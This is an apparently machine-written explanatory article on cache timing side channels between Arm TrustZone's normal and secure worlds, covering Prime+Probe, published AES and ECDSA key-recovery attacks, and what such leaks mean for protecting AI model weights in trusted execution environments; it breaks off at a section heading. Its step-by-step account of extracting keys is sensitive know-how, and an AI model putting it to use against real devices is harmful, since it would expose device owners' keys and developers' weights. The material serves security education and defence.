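# Cache timing side channels between trusted and untrusted worlds, and the threat to AI model weights on shared hardware

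## How two worlds share one chip, and what a model keeps there

A cache timing side channel leaks information between two programs that run on the same processor and share its cache, the small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. The leak remains even when the processor blocks one program from accessing the other's memory, because each program's use of the cache changes how long the other's memory accesses take. A program can time its own accesses to infer some of what the other is doing. Researchers first used this effect to target encryption keys. The same chips now also run AI models, and some owners place those models in protected parts of the chip so that nobody can copy the weights, the numbers that training produces. Whether a shared cache undermines that protection depends on how the cache works, what the protection covers and which of the model's secrets affect its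 use of memory.

### From core to cache to DRAM

A processor core computes on values in its registers, a few dozen slots inside the core. Everything else has to come from memory, which is mainly DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), chips that hold gigabytes but respond slowly. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) reports that an access to the innermost cache takes about 0.3 nanoseconds and an access to DRAM takes 50 to 150 nanoseconds. The gap had widened over decades as processor speed grew by roughly 60% a year while DRAM latency shrank by only 7% to 9%.

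Caches sit in levels between the processor's cores and DRAM. Each core usually has its own small level-one (L1) cache, backed by a larger, slower level-two (L2) cache that several cores often share. When a core needs a value, the hardware checks L1, then L2, and goes to DRAM only if neither has it. Finding the value in a cache is called a hit, and failing to find it is called a miss. After a miss, the hardware leaves a copy in the cache so that the next access will be quick.

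The difference in load time between a cache hit and a miss is large enough for ordinary software to detect. *TruSense* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues) reports that loads on an Arm Cortex-A8 processor took an average of 90 clock ticks from L1, 107 from L2 and 311 from DRAM. These counts presumably include the time taken by the measurement itself, since an L1 hit alone needs only a few ticks. *ARMageddon* (Lipp, Gruss and colleagues, 2016) reports that misses on a OnePlus One phone took more than 500 cycles on average.

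A cache stores data in fixed-size blocks, commonly 64 bytes, each in a slot called a cache line. Designers group the lines into cache sets and let a block's address decide which set it goes into, so that the hardware doesn't have to search the whole cache at every access. According to Tromer and colleagues, in a cache with *S* sets and lines of *B* bytes, the block that starts at address *a* can go only into set ⌊*a*/*B*⌋ mod *S*. With *W* lines in each set, the cache holds *B* · *S* · *W* bytes. The faster cores of the Samsung Galaxy S6, one of the phones that Lipp and colleagues tested, share an L2 cache of 2,048 sets with 16 lines each, or 2 megabytes at 64 bytes a line. For every gigabyte of DRAM, 8,192 blocks map to each set, which can hold only 16 of them at a time.

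When a new block arrives at a full set, the cache has to remove another block, which is called eviction. A replacement policy built into the hardware chooses which block to evict. Many processors tend to evict the block that has gone unused the longest. Lipp and colleagues point out that in the L2 caches of Arm processors the choice is in practice close to random, which makes an outsider's measurements noisier. No data is lost, because DRAM already holds the data or receives the updated copy, but the next access to the evicted block is slow.

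### TrustZone: one processor, two worlds

TrustZone is a set of security extensions that Arm, the British company behind the processor designs in most phones, added to its application processors in 2004. *Demystifying Arm TrustZone* (Pinto and Santos, 2019) reports that the technology then remained obscure for a long time. Chip manufacturers often made developers sign non-disclosure agreements before revealing any details of the architecture, and for nearly ten years device makers used TrustZone mostly for proprietary services whose security outsiders could hardly examine. Samsung's Knox, Android's key store and OP-TEE (an open-source operating system for the protected side) have since built on it.

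The extensions divide a chip's hardware and software into a normal world and a secure world. The normal world runs the ordinary operating system, such as Android, and all its apps. The secure world runs a much smaller operating system with a few trusted services, such as key management. Because the secure world has less code, it gives an attacker fewer openings. It is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated space meant to protect code and data even from the machine's own operating system.

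The two worlds take turns on the same cores. A core can switch between them only through the secure monitor, a small program that runs at the highest privilege level. Suppose an app in the normal world needs a signature made with a protected key. The operating system issues a special call, and the core enters the monitor. The monitor saves the normal world's register contents, loads those of the secure world and changes the non-secure bit, which records which world the core is in. The secure service then runs, and the core returns to the normal world through the monitor in the same way.

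In the white paper that sets out the design, Arm (2008) argued against the alternative, a second processor reserved for security, because a separate processor takes up silicon, is usually weaker than the main one, and has to exchange data through slow external memory. Sharing one processor avoids all three problems. On a chip with several cores, each core switches worlds independently, so one core can run secure-world code while the others run ordinary apps.

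The non-secure bit travels with every memory request a core makes. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a later guide to TrustZone, suggests thinking of it as one more address bit, so that the same address in secure and non-secure memory refers to two different places. Software in the normal world can form only non-secure addresses, while secure software can form both kinds. At the DRAM, a controller splits the memory into secure and non-secure regions and blocks requests of the wrong kind, and only secure-world software can move the boundaries. Pinto and Santos caution that this controller is optional and that some older chips could not partition their DRAM at all.

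### What the non-secure bit leaves open

Each cache line has a tag that records which address its data came from, and the tag also includes the bit that marks the line as secure or non-secure. This protects the contents of secure lines, because requests from the normal world never hit them, even when the rest of the address matches, and the normal world's commands for cleaning the cache cannot affect them.

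The bit does not, however, protect a line from eviction. Arm's white paper states that, apart from lines that software has locked in place, the hardware can evict any line to make room for new data "regardless of its security state", so a load in either world can evict the other world's lines. Chip makers' manuals describe the same arrangement. Intel's *Arria® 10 Hard Processor System Technical Reference Manual* (2025), for a chip with Arm cores, describes secure and non-secure lines side by side in both levels of cache. In Microchip's *30.6.12.5 Cache*, a manual page on a flash-memory cache, a non-secure miss replaces a line even if the line held secure data.

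Arm lets the two worlds share the cache because the processor would otherwise have to empty it at every switch, and both worlds would then start again with slow accesses. Sharing also lets them exchange data quickly. In Arm's example, a media player loads encrypted audio in the normal world, and the secure world decrypts it straight from the cached lines. Zhang and colleagues accordingly trace the leak to a fundamental design choice made for performance, so it is not a programming mistake that a patch could correct.

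The attackers TrustZone is meant to withstand are well placed to exploit that choice. Arm's stated aim was to keep sensitive data safe whatever the less trusted operating environment does. Trusted Firmware-A's *Generic Threat Model*, which covers Arm's reference implementation of the secure monitor, lists malicious code at every level of the normal world as a threat, including apps, the operating system, and any hypervisor (the software that runs several operating systems on one machine). A hostile operating system is better equipped for a cache attack than a hostile app. It knows the physical address of each piece of its own memory, and therefore which cache set that piece belongs to. It can also read the processor's precise cycle counter, which apps cannot do on the processor that Zhang and colleagues used.

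Arm foresaw part of this. The white paper describes a setting that lets the secure world block normal-world software from the performance counters, which time code and count events such as evictions, to stop attackers from using them against secure software. But an attacker can still use any other clock precise enough to tell a cache hit from a miss.

### A worked example on four sets

The standard way to observe another program through cache contention is Prime+Probe, which Tromer, Osvik and Shamir introduced. The observer fills cache sets with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times reads of that data to find out which parts the victim has displaced.

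An imaginary cache has four sets, numbered 0 to 3, with two 16-byte lines in each set, so it holds 128 bytes. An observer in the normal world fills the cache by reading eight blocks of its own memory, two for each set. A service in the secure world then reads one value at address 160. That address belongs to block 10, because 160/16 = 10, and block 10 goes into set 2, because 10 divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 2. Set 2 is full, so the hardware evicts one of the observer's two blocks from it. The observer then reads its eight blocks again and times each set.

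| Set | Before the victim runs | After the victim runs | Observer's second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | observer, observer | observer, observer | fast |
| 1 | observer, observer | observer, observer | fast |
| 2 | observer, observer | observer, victim | slow |
| 3 | observer, observer | observer, observer | fast |

The observer can now infer that the victim touched set 2. It cannot tell which block the victim read, since blocks 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on all share that set, or which of the block's 16 bytes the victim needed. Most importantly, it cannot tell what value was stored there, because the timings would be identical whether address 160 held a 7 or a 200. The observer never tried to read any memory but its own, so the non-secure bit had nothing to block.

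An observation like this can reveal a secret when the secret decides which address the victim reads. If the secure service keeps a table of four blocks, one in each set, and looks up the block whose number equals a secret digit from 0 to 3, the slow set reveals the digit. If the service instead read all four blocks every time and kept only the one it needed, all four sets would be slow on every run, and the observer would learn nothing about the digit. Programmers call such code data-oblivious, or constant-time, because neither its memory accesses nor its running time depends on secret values.

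Real encryption software has often resembled the leaky version. AES, the most widely used cipher, runs fast in software when the programmer replaces some of its arithmetic with lookups in precomputed tables. In the first round, each lookup position is a byte of the message combined with a byte of the key. A 64-byte cache line holds 16 four-byte table entries, so an observer who sees which line the victim used can narrow 256 possible positions down to 16. An observer who also knows the message learns four of the eight bits in a key byte, and can work out the rest from later rounds. Tromer and colleagues used this method to recover the complete key of an encrypted Linux disk after 800 writes to it, taking 65 milliseconds to measure and three seconds to analyze.

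Measurements on a real chip are much noisier than the table above. The victim touches many sets besides the one of interest, other programs disturb the cache, and a near-random replacement policy may evict the wrong line. Observers therefore repeat the cycle many times and look for a statistical pattern, which generally requires a victim that performs the same secret operation repeatedly.

### Side channels, covert channels and physical probes

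In a side channel, the victim leaks information unintentionally. In a covert channel, a sender and a receiver deliberately use the same kind of effect to pass messages across a boundary that should keep them apart. For example, the sender can fill a cache set to signal a one and leave it alone to signal a zero. Covert channels came first in the literature on caches. Tromer and colleagues credit a 1992 paper by Hu with first considering leakage through cache state, and Hu had deliberate transmission in mind. A covert-channel experiment shows that a signal can cross the boundary, and the channel's speed suggests how much could cross under ideal conditions. But the sender makes its signal as clear as possible, while a victim doing its ordinary work may emit a far weaker signal, or one unrelated to any secret.

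Chips also leak information through the power they draw, which varies slightly between operations, and through the electromagnetic radiation they give off. Researchers have recovered keys from both. Measuring either requires a probe or an antenna close to the device, and usually possession of it. A cache timing attack requires co-location, meaning that the attacker's software has to run on the same physical chip as the victim's. On a phone, an installed app meets that condition. In a data centre, an attacker has to get a program onto the same server as the target, which depends on how the operator assigns customers to machines. Programs on the same chip may also share DRAM, which has timing effects of its own, and GPUs (graphics processors, which run most large AI models) contain caches too.

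Security documents treat physical attacks separately from software attacks, so a reader has to check which ones a given security guarantee covers. Arm's white paper sorts attacks into "hack" attacks, which use only software; "shack" attacks, which use cheap electronics and physical access to the device; and "lab" attacks, which use equipment such as electron microscopes. It places lab attacks outside TrustZone's protection. Trusted Firmware-A likewise does not cover power analysis or tampering with the chip. Under Arm's scheme, a cache timing attack is a hack attack, which is the cheapest kind and the easiest to repeat on many devices.

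### Other trusted execution environments

TrustZone has a single secure world, and all trusted services share it unless the secure software keeps them apart. Other trusted execution environments (TEEs) have the boundary in a different place.

- Intel SGX protects "enclaves", portions of individual programs, and its hardware isolates them from one another as well as from the operating system, a contrast with TrustZone that *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) draws.
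- AMD SEV encrypts the memory of an entire virtual machine, so that the cloud operator's hypervisor cannot read it.
- Confidential GPUs extend the protected space from the processor to the graphics chip that does most of a large model's arithmetic.

Arm has itself gone further with its Armv9 designs, in which an optional extension adds two more worlds to the original pair.

Cloud companies sell the use of such environments as confidential computing. Without it, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host machine's memory, according to the *Security Model* published by Cohere, a developer of language models. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* lists side-channel and physical attacks among the risks that the technology does not fully remove.

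### Weights, activations and architecture

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers, each taking the output of the layer before it. During inference, when the network runs on a new input, the machine handles three kinds of information that somebody may want to keep secret.

The weights are the numbers that the network acquired in training, and they stay fixed during inference. The owner can encrypt them while they are stored in a file on disk or flash. To run the model, the software loads them into DRAM, and they then pass through the caches to the cores. They rarely all fit in a cache at once, so the cache usually holds a small part of the model and evicts old weights as new ones arrive. MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network made for phones, has about 3.5 million weights, or 14 megabytes at four bytes each, which is seven times the L2 cache of the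 Galaxy S6 described above. A language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes.

Activations are the intermediate values the network computes from one input. They occupy working buffers in DRAM and the caches, usually for a fraction of a second before the software overwrites them. Language models keep some of them for as long as they are processing a text.

The architecture is the number, type and size of the layers. A file or the compiled program describes it, but it also shows in how the model runs. A large layer reads more blocks and takes longer than a small one, and different types of layer read memory in different patterns.

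There are different reasons to protect a model's weights, architecture and activations. Weights are expensive to produce because training takes data, computing time and expertise, and a thief who has them can run, sell or retrain the model and ignore the owner's terms and safeguards. Weights can also reveal private facts about the training data. An architecture is worth less on its own, and many developers publish theirs, but an undisclosed one is a trade secret and would help anyone who wants to imitate the model. Activations matter more to the user than to the owner, since they derive from the user's question, photograph or voice. Confidential computing is meant to protect both parties. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lays out principles for running models inside TEEs. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, describes the aims as securing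 the weights and keeping users' data private. NVIDIA proposes a similar division for models that run on a customer's own premises, where the developer would keep exclusive control of the weights and the customer would control the inputs and where the outputs go.

The four-set example suggests that, of these secrets, a cache should reveal the architecture most readily. In an ordinary layer, the processor multiplies every weight by some activation, in an order set by the layer's dimensions, so it reads the same addresses whether a particular weight is 0.2 or −3. The pattern of accesses therefore depends on the architecture, as it did on the secret digit in the leaky lookup, but not on the values of the weights. This reasoning fails wherever the software takes a shortcut that depends on a value, such as skipping a multiplication by zero, and it does not rule out attacks that do more than observe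 the cache.

TrustZone can already hold a complete small model. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) note that an intruder with full control of a device's operating system can copy any weights stored there. In their design, the developer encrypts and signs the model and burns a master key into the chip's fuses, where only the secure world can access it. The normal world passes the encrypted file to the secure world, which checks the signature, derives the decryption key, decrypts the model and runs it. They built the system on an NVIDIA Jetson board with a network that recognises handwritten digits, and timed inference with MobileNetV2. Existing models ran without changes, with 6% more inference latency. Under the threat model, the attacker has complete control of the normal world, but side-channel attacks are out of scope. The normal world never handles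 decrypted weights, but they still pass through caches where they compete for space with the normal world's data.

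## 2004 to 2016: the first leaks through TrustZone's shared cache

Arm introduced TrustZone in 2004, but researchers published no timing attack on its shared cache until 2016. That year three groups showed, in different ways, that code in the normal world could use the cache to infer what the secure world was doing, and two of them recovered a complete encryption key. None of the groups worked with neural networks, but their results matter to anyone who stores a model's weights encrypted, because an attacker who recovers the key can decrypt the weights.

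### Why Arm shared the cache, and why attacks looked difficult

Sharing the cache spares the processor from emptying it at every switch between worlds, and it also makes more of the cache usable. Secure services run only briefly, so a share permanently reserved for them would sit idle the rest of the time. Zhang and colleagues name this gain in usable space as part of the purpose of the design. Arm allows the same sharing in the translation lookaside buffer, a small cache of recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. If a chip maker labels the buffer's entries by world, the processor does not need to clear them at a switch.

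By 2016, researchers had been attacking the caches of Intel's desktop and server processors for a decade, but they had made less progress on Arm chips. Several researchers working on Arm had used a method that Daniel Bernstein published in 2005, which times whole encryptions and looks for statistical patterns without filling the cache first. According to Lipp and colleagues, this took about a billion encryptions and several hours on Arm devices, and every cache attack on a smartphone had required the attacker and victim to share a core. The faster attacks, in which a program on one core spies on another core, relied on features of Intel chips that Arm chips often lacked.

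A shared cache is inclusive if it must hold a copy of everything in the cores' private L1 caches. When an inclusive cache evicts a line, the hardware must also remove that line from every L1, so an attacker on one core can force another core to fetch its data from DRAM again. Without inclusion, the victim can keep reading its private copy, and the attacker sees no change. Intel's shared caches were inclusive. The L2 cache in the Alcatel One Touch Pop 2, an Android phone, was inclusive for instructions but not for data, and the one in the OnePlus One was not inclusive.

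The near-random replacement policy of Arm's L2 caches also added noise to the measurements. An observer may evict some of its own data while filling a cache set, and again while timing its reads. The resulting slow reads look just like those caused by the victim's activity.

Attackers also needed a clock. Any program on an Intel chip can read a counter with a resolution finer than a nanosecond, whereas Arm reserves its cycle counter for the operating system by default. Apps on most Arm processors also had no instruction for removing a chosen line from the cache, which attackers on Intel chips relied on.

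### ARMageddon: three phones and one bit from the secure world

Lipp and colleagues, at Graz University of Technology, overcame these obstacles with an app that needed no permissions and ran on unmodified phones: the OnePlus One, the Alcatel and the Samsung Galaxy S6. They relied on cache coherence instead of inclusion. Coherence keeps the cores' copies of the same data consistent, and when one core needs data that another has cached, the hardware can fetch it from the other core's cache. On the OnePlus One this added about 40 cycles on average, while fetching from DRAM took more than 500, so the app could use a single timing threshold to tell whether any core had recently used the data.

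The researchers dealt with random replacement by testing more than 4,200 memory access patterns. On the Alcatel phone, the pattern they chose evicted its target 99.9% of the time and was over thirty times faster than a simple pass through a long list of addresses. They timed memory accesses with functions that Android left open to apps, or with a second thread that only counted. Each method was precise enough to tell cache hits from misses.

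In the most striking results, one app spied on another, telling taps from swipes and working out the lengths of typed words. Two cooperating apps on the Galaxy S6 exchanged 1.1 million bits a second through the cache, with an error rate of 1.1%. These results do not carry over to TrustZone, because they depended on memory that both programs could read, such as Android's shared code libraries. Zhang and colleagues point out that TrustZone's memory protection prevents that kind of sharing between the worlds. An attacker in the normal world has to use Prime+Probe instead. When Lipp and colleagues tried both approaches on AES, Prime+Probe needed three times as many measurements for the same accuracy.

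Their TrustZone experiment was more modest. The Alcatel phone's secure world contains a service that creates RSA keys and signs data with them. Lipp and colleagues ran Prime+Probe around calls to this service, using several valid keys and an invalid one. Signing with a valid key left a reproducible trace in roughly sets 250 to 320 of the cache's 512, so an observer could tell a valid key from an invalid one.

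That is one bit of information, and Lipp and colleagues concede that the service's total running time might reveal it too. They had no source code for the secure operating system or its services, and did not try to extract a key. They conclude that any service in the secure world is open to attack, which is more than their experiment showed.

Unlike the Alcatel, the Galaxy S6 had a defence that emptied the cache whenever the processor entered or left the secure world, so an observer who waited for the service to finish would find no trace of it. But the phone has eight cores, and the normal world can keep running on some of them while the service runs on another. Lipp and colleagues report that the attack worked again once they repeatedly filled and timed the cache while the service was running.

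Green, Irazoqui and colleagues (2017) argued in *AutoLock* that this line of work had made Arm chips look more vulnerable than they were. They had discovered a feature that stops one core from evicting a line from an inclusive L2 cache while another core holds a copy in its L1. Arm's manuals do not mention the feature, and the only public description was in a patent. All four Arm-designed cores they tested had it, but Qualcomm's Krait 450 did not.

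Green and colleagues tried to explain why Lipp and colleagues had never encountered the feature. They assume that the OnePlus One's Qualcomm processor lacked it too. They believe that on the Alcatel, other activity on the victim's core happened to clear its L1 cache. On the Galaxy S6, Samsung had left a cache-flushing command open to apps, which made eviction unnecessary. This cannot explain the Galaxy S6's TrustZone test, because cache commands from the normal world do not affect secure lines. Lipp and colleagues described that test in two sentences and gave no measurements, so it is weaker evidence than their result on the Alcatel.

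AutoLock is not a dependable defence. On a Cortex-A15 processor with AutoLock, Green and colleagues ran a standard attack on AES from a different core and recovered no more than 5 of the 16 key bytes after 400,000 encryptions. When they watched every line of the cipher's lookup tables instead of one line per table, they recovered the whole key from fewer than 100,000 encryptions. A hostile operating system can get around AutoLock more easily by scheduling the secure service on the same core as its own observer, where AutoLock has no effect.

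### How a lookup table gives away a key

AES with a 128-bit key encrypts a 16-byte block of data in ten rounds. Fast software versions keep four tables of 256 four-byte entries each. One table fills 16 cache lines of 64 bytes. Line 0 holds entries 0 to 15, line 1 holds entries 16 to 31, and so on. In the first round, the program computes the number of each entry it looks up by taking the exclusive or (XOR) of a message byte and the matching key byte. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

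Suppose a key byte is 10110110 in binary (182) and the message byte is 00100101 (37). Their XOR is 10010011, or 147, so the program reads entry 147, which lies in line 9. An observer who detects a read from line 9 knows that the entry's number is between 144 and 159, all of which begin with 1001 in binary. The message byte begins with 0010, and XOR undoes itself, so the observer can XOR 1001 with 0010 to get 1011, the first half of the key byte. The second half stays hidden because it affects only which of the line's 16 entries the program reads. Across all 16 key bytes, the observer learns 64 bits of the key, which leaves 2^64 possibilities.

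A real observer learns only which cache lines the program has touched by the end of an encryption, rather than seeing each lookup as it happens. A typical encryption makes 160 lookups, 40 in each table, so it touches most lines whatever the key is. Green and colleagues put the chance that a given line stays untouched at (1 − 16/256)^40, or about 7.6%.

The observer learns from the untouched lines, because each rules out one value for the first half of the key byte. If the message byte begins with 0111 and line 9 stays untouched, that half cannot be 1001 XOR 0111, which is 1110. More encryptions with other messages eliminate the remaining wrong values until only 1011 is left. With noisy measurements, the observer has to compare averages instead of eliminating values outright, and needs many more encryptions.

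An attacker can get the missing bits from the last round, where each byte of the encrypted output is the XOR of a table value and a byte of that round's key. The entries on one cache line are numbered consecutively, but their values are scattered. Each encryption therefore leaves a different set of candidates for the whole key byte, and eventually only the correct byte appears in every set. Anyone who has the last round's key can calculate the original key. Zhang and colleagues describe their attack in terms of this round.

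Sometimes the first round alone is almost enough to recover the key. Lipp and colleagues found that Bouncy Castle, a Java encryption library used in many Android apps, placed its tables at a new offset from the cache-line boundaries each time a program started. The table entries therefore no longer fall into the same groups of 16, and different cache lines reveal different bits. The researchers note that this may leave an attacker only 20 bits to guess on average, or about a million keys, which a computer can try quickly.

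### TruSpy: a complete key from the secure world

*TruSpy* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2016), a preprint whose later version is *TruSense*, showed that the normal world could recover a full 128-bit key from a table-based AES program in TrustZone. The researchers ran the attack on a development board with a single Cortex-A8 core. For the secure world, they wrote about 800 lines of software and added the AES code from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library (version 1.0.1f).

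The processor had only one core, so both worlds used the same L1 cache. Zhang and colleagues observed L1 to avoid the noise from random replacement in L2. The attacker made one pass of Prime+Probe for each encryption it requested from the secure world. TrustZone did not let the normal world interrupt the service, so each pass showed only the combined traces of a whole encryption. The researchers ran the attack first with control of the operating system and then from an ordinary app without special permissions.

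| | With control of the operating system | From an ordinary app |
|---|---|---|
| Physical addresses of the attacker's memory | known | unknown |
| Average measured time of an L1 hit | 91 ticks | 1,745 ticks |
| Standard deviation of that time | 4 ticks | 1,166 ticks |
| Encryptions needed for the full key | about 3,000 | about 9,000 |
| Time, including analysis | about 2.5 seconds | about 14 minutes |

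(Zhang and colleagues label these L1 times as microseconds, but an L1 hit cannot take that long, and they give almost the same figure in clock ticks elsewhere.)

The app's timings were poor because it had to request each clock reading from the operating system. Each request took far longer than the 17 ticks that separate an L1 hit from an L2 hit, and its duration varied by far more than that. Zhang and colleagues estimated the distribution of timings for each cache level and chose the cut-off expected to sort the most readings correctly. The app also could not directly find out which cache sets its memory belonged to, so it looked for memory in which the AES tables left a recognisable pattern of evictions.

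The app spent most of the 14 minutes loading large amounts of memory because it could not precisely target the secure world's cache lines. Without privileges, the attack took more than 300 times as long but needed only three times as many encryptions. An operating system that denies apps access to its clock and address tables can therefore delay such an attack but not prevent it.

The setup favoured the attacker in one respect, because the AES tables always sat at the same physical address. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had found this address by reverse engineering. They also tested what would happen if the secure world placed its code at a random location. At first the app failed to find the tables after 200,000 encryptions and more than five hours. Once they subtracted the cache activity caused by the timing requests, 20,000 encryptions were enough to find them.

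Doupe, Ahn and several co-authors (2018) later reduced the noise by counting how many cache lines the other world had occupied, without tracking which ones. That works well for a covert channel between the worlds, because the sender can choose how much of the cache to fill. The AES attack needs to identify the specific lines, because the key determines which ones the program reads.

### A leak that needs no clock

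Guanciale, Nemati and colleagues (2016), in *Cache Storage Channels*, recovered a 128-bit AES key from TrustZone on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small hobby computer, using a storage channel instead of timing. Brumley's *Cache storage attacks* distinguishes storage channels, which carry information in bits that the system already holds, from timing channels, which carry it in delays. Brumley's example used the debugging facilities of some embedded processors to attack AES software through the cache.

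Guanciale and colleagues instead used aliases, two addresses that the operating system assigns to the same physical memory. If the processor caches accesses through one address but not the other, the cache and DRAM can hold different values for the same location. A later read through the cached address returns the cache's value if the line is still there and DRAM's value if the victim has evicted it, so the attacker can detect the eviction from the value returned. The attacker then infers key bits from the evicted lines, as in a timing attack.

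This channel has much less noise than a timing channel, and a defender cannot close it by taking precise clocks away from the normal world. But the attacker has to control the operating system, because an ordinary app cannot set up mismatched addresses of this kind. This requirement does little to protect TrustZone, which is meant to withstand a hostile operating system. Zhang and colleagues stress that their own attack needs neither control of the operating system nor what they call programming faults at the hardware level.

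### What the attacks required

The key recoveries depended on AES code that was already out of date or was chosen for its known weakness. Zhang and colleagues picked table-based AES because earlier studies had used it as a benchmark, and they acknowledge that newer hardware can run AES without tables in memory. Lipp and colleagues list safer options that existed by 2016. OpenSSL 1.0.2 could compute AES without the tables on Arm chips with a suitable vector unit, and Armv8 processors had AES instructions. But old code was still common. The Alcatel phone shipped with an OpenSSL version that used the tables, and Bouncy Castle 1.5 used them by default.

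The attacker also had to make the victim encrypt thousands of times under the same key, and had to know either the messages or the encrypted outputs. Some services allow this by design. Tromer and colleagues give the examples of a user who can write to one file on an encrypted disk and a user who can send data through a virtual private network that protects everybody's traffic with one key. Many secure-world services are also designed to answer requests from the normal world. A service that uses a key only once, when the device starts, would give this attacker far too few observations.

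Zhang and colleagues put the vulnerable code into the secure world themselves, and Lipp and colleagues tested a commercial service without extracting its key. Neither experiment showed that the secure world of a commercial product would leak a key through cache timing. Ryan, who later extracted a key from Qualcomm's keystore, wrote that researchers had broken Intel SGX's security promises many times but had still not studied such attacks on TrustZone thoroughly.

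## 2017 to 2024: a commercial signing key extracted, and the defences tried

*Hardware-Backed Heist* (Ryan, 2019) showed that a cache attack could extract a key from the secure world of a commercial phone. Ryan, a consultant at the security firm NCC Group, began the work around March 2017. The attack used only software and recovered a 256-bit signing key from a Nexus 5X, a Google phone with a Qualcomm chip. Qualcomm had written its signing code to resist cache attacks, but one small step still depended on a secret.

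### What the keystore protects

An Android app can use the phone's hardware-backed keystore to create a private key in the secure world and sign data with it. The key should never leave the secure world, so a server can send the phone a random challenge, check the signature on the reply and conclude that it is dealing with the same device as before. Google and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, both recommend the keystore for this purpose.

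An attacker who controls Android can ask the keystore to sign anything, but only until the owner removes the malware. A stolen key keeps working after that, and on any machine. Ryan told Threatpost, a security news site, that stolen keys could also help someone make counterfeit devices that a manufacturer couldn't tell from real ones.

### What a hostile operating system can see

Ryan's attack started from full control of Android. Zhang and colleagues had measured the cache only once per encryption because they believed that the normal world could not interrupt a secure service. Ryan found that an interrupt arriving while secure code was running went first to the secure monitor, which handed it straight to Android because Android needs prompt interrupts to work. Android could therefore pause the service many times during one signature and inspect the caches each time. These inspections revealed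 the order of the service's memory accesses, which a single measurement at the end cannot show.

The measurements were also less noisy, because an operating system can count cache misses directly with the processor's performance counters instead of timing its reads. Ryan's code counted its own misses, so a ban on counting events inside the secure world would not have stopped it.

A cache attack can't distinguish between two pieces of code in the same 64-byte cache line, and part of Ryan's attack needed finer detail. Ryan got it from the branch target buffer, a small memory where the processor records where recent jumps led so that it can predict the next ones. Entries in the buffer compete for space as cache lines do, so Prime+Probe works on them too. On the Nexus 5X, this technique could distinguish between blocks of code only 16 bytes long.

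The pauses slowed the phone, and each signature took about four seconds. The code that switched between worlds also used certain cache sets at every pause, which hid the signing service's use of them.

### A branch in hardened code

The keystore signs with ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm. For each signature, the program picks a new secret number called a nonce and multiplies a fixed point on a curve by it. Qualcomm's code works through the nonce four bits at a time, and for each group it fetches one of eight precomputed points from a table. If it read only the entry it needed, an attacker could tell from the cache which entry that was, as with the AES tables.

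Qualcomm's programmers had guarded against this. Their code read all eight entries every time and applied a value called a mask to each, keeping one entry and discarding the other seven. The code also started reading at a randomly chosen entry, so the reads alone did not reveal which entry it kept.

The leak was in the step that prepared the masks. The program made an extra jump only for the entry it was going to keep, and that jump left a trace in the branch target buffer. Suppose the data cache shows that the reads began at entry 7, and the branch target buffer shows that the fifth mask was the one set to keep. The program read the entries in the order 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, so it kept entry 3. A similar branch at the end of the calculation revealed the last bit of the nonce.

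Ryan also examined one version of the software on Google's Pixel XL. It used the same algorithm but prepared the masks without branching, so it did not have this leak.

### From four bits to the whole key

The two leaks together revealed the first three bits of a nonce and the last one, or four bits out of 256. The formula for a signature shows why that was enough. If *x* is the private key, *k* the nonce, *m* a number computed from the message and *q* a fixed public prime, the signature consists of a number *r*, which depends on *k*, and a number *s*:

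*s* = *k*⁻¹(*m* + *r**x*) mod *q*

Rearranging gives *k* = *s*⁻¹*m* + *s*⁻¹*r* · *x* mod *q*. The attacker knows *m*, *r* and *s*, so only *k* and *x* are unknown. An attacker who learned a complete nonce could calculate the key from that one signature. Otherwise, more signatures alone do not help, because each new equation adds another unknown nonce. Partial knowledge of the nonces makes it possible to recover the key.

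In a toy version, *q* is 17 and the key *x* is a number from 0 to 16. The first signature gives the nonce as *k* = 3 + 5*x* mod 17, and a leak shows that *k* is between 0 and 3, so the key must be 0, 3, 10 or 13. A second signature gives *k* = 1 + 3*x* mod 17, with a nonce between 8 and 11. That allows only 3, 8, 9 and 14, so the key is 3, the only value that fits both signatures.

A 256-bit key has too many candidates to list, so attackers use lattice reduction, which searches a regular grid of points in many dimensions for one that fits all the constraints. Four bits from each of 64 signatures add up to 256 bits, but in practice the method works reliably with about 80 signatures.

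Ryan first tuned the attack with a known key and then had the phone generate an unknown one. Collecting 12,000 signatures took 14 hours. The software discarded 3,488 of them because it could not find all the table lookups, and it made guesses about the rest only when confidence was high. This left 102 usable signatures, two of which contained errors. Since errors can ruin the calculation, the software tried random selections of 84, each with about a 3% chance of containing no errors. The fifth selection produced the key, and the analysis took less than half an hour.

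Ryan acknowledges that the circumstances were favourable. The branch target buffer was barely fine-grained enough to separate the branches that mattered, and the table happened to lie in cache sets that the switching code rarely used. The attack was also built for one software version on one phone. An app developer could have slowed it greatly by limiting how often the key could sign or by requiring a fingerprint for each signature.

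### Disclosure and the patch

According to Threatpost, Ryan reported the flaw on 19 March 2018 and Qualcomm notified its customers on 1 October. Phone makers and carriers then began a six-month process of recertifying their software. Public disclosure must have come in April 2019, not April 2018 as Ryan's paper states, because the same paragraph of the paper describes Qualcomm working on a fix until October 2018.

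The flaw first appeared in public as CVE-2018-11976 in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* (2019) of 1 April, which rated it critical and included the fix in the patch level dated 5 April. Ryan's paper followed on 22 April. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published its entry, *CVE-2018-11976*, on 24 May.

Qualcomm counted 35 affected chipsets. The NVD entry lists chips for phones, cars, wearables and network equipment, but not the Snapdragon 808, the chip in Ryan's Nexus 5X. It rates the flaw as requiring only low privileges, although Ryan's attack required control of the operating system. Because phones need an update to get the fix, Ryan advised users to check that theirs had the latest firmware.

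### Channels that need an accomplice

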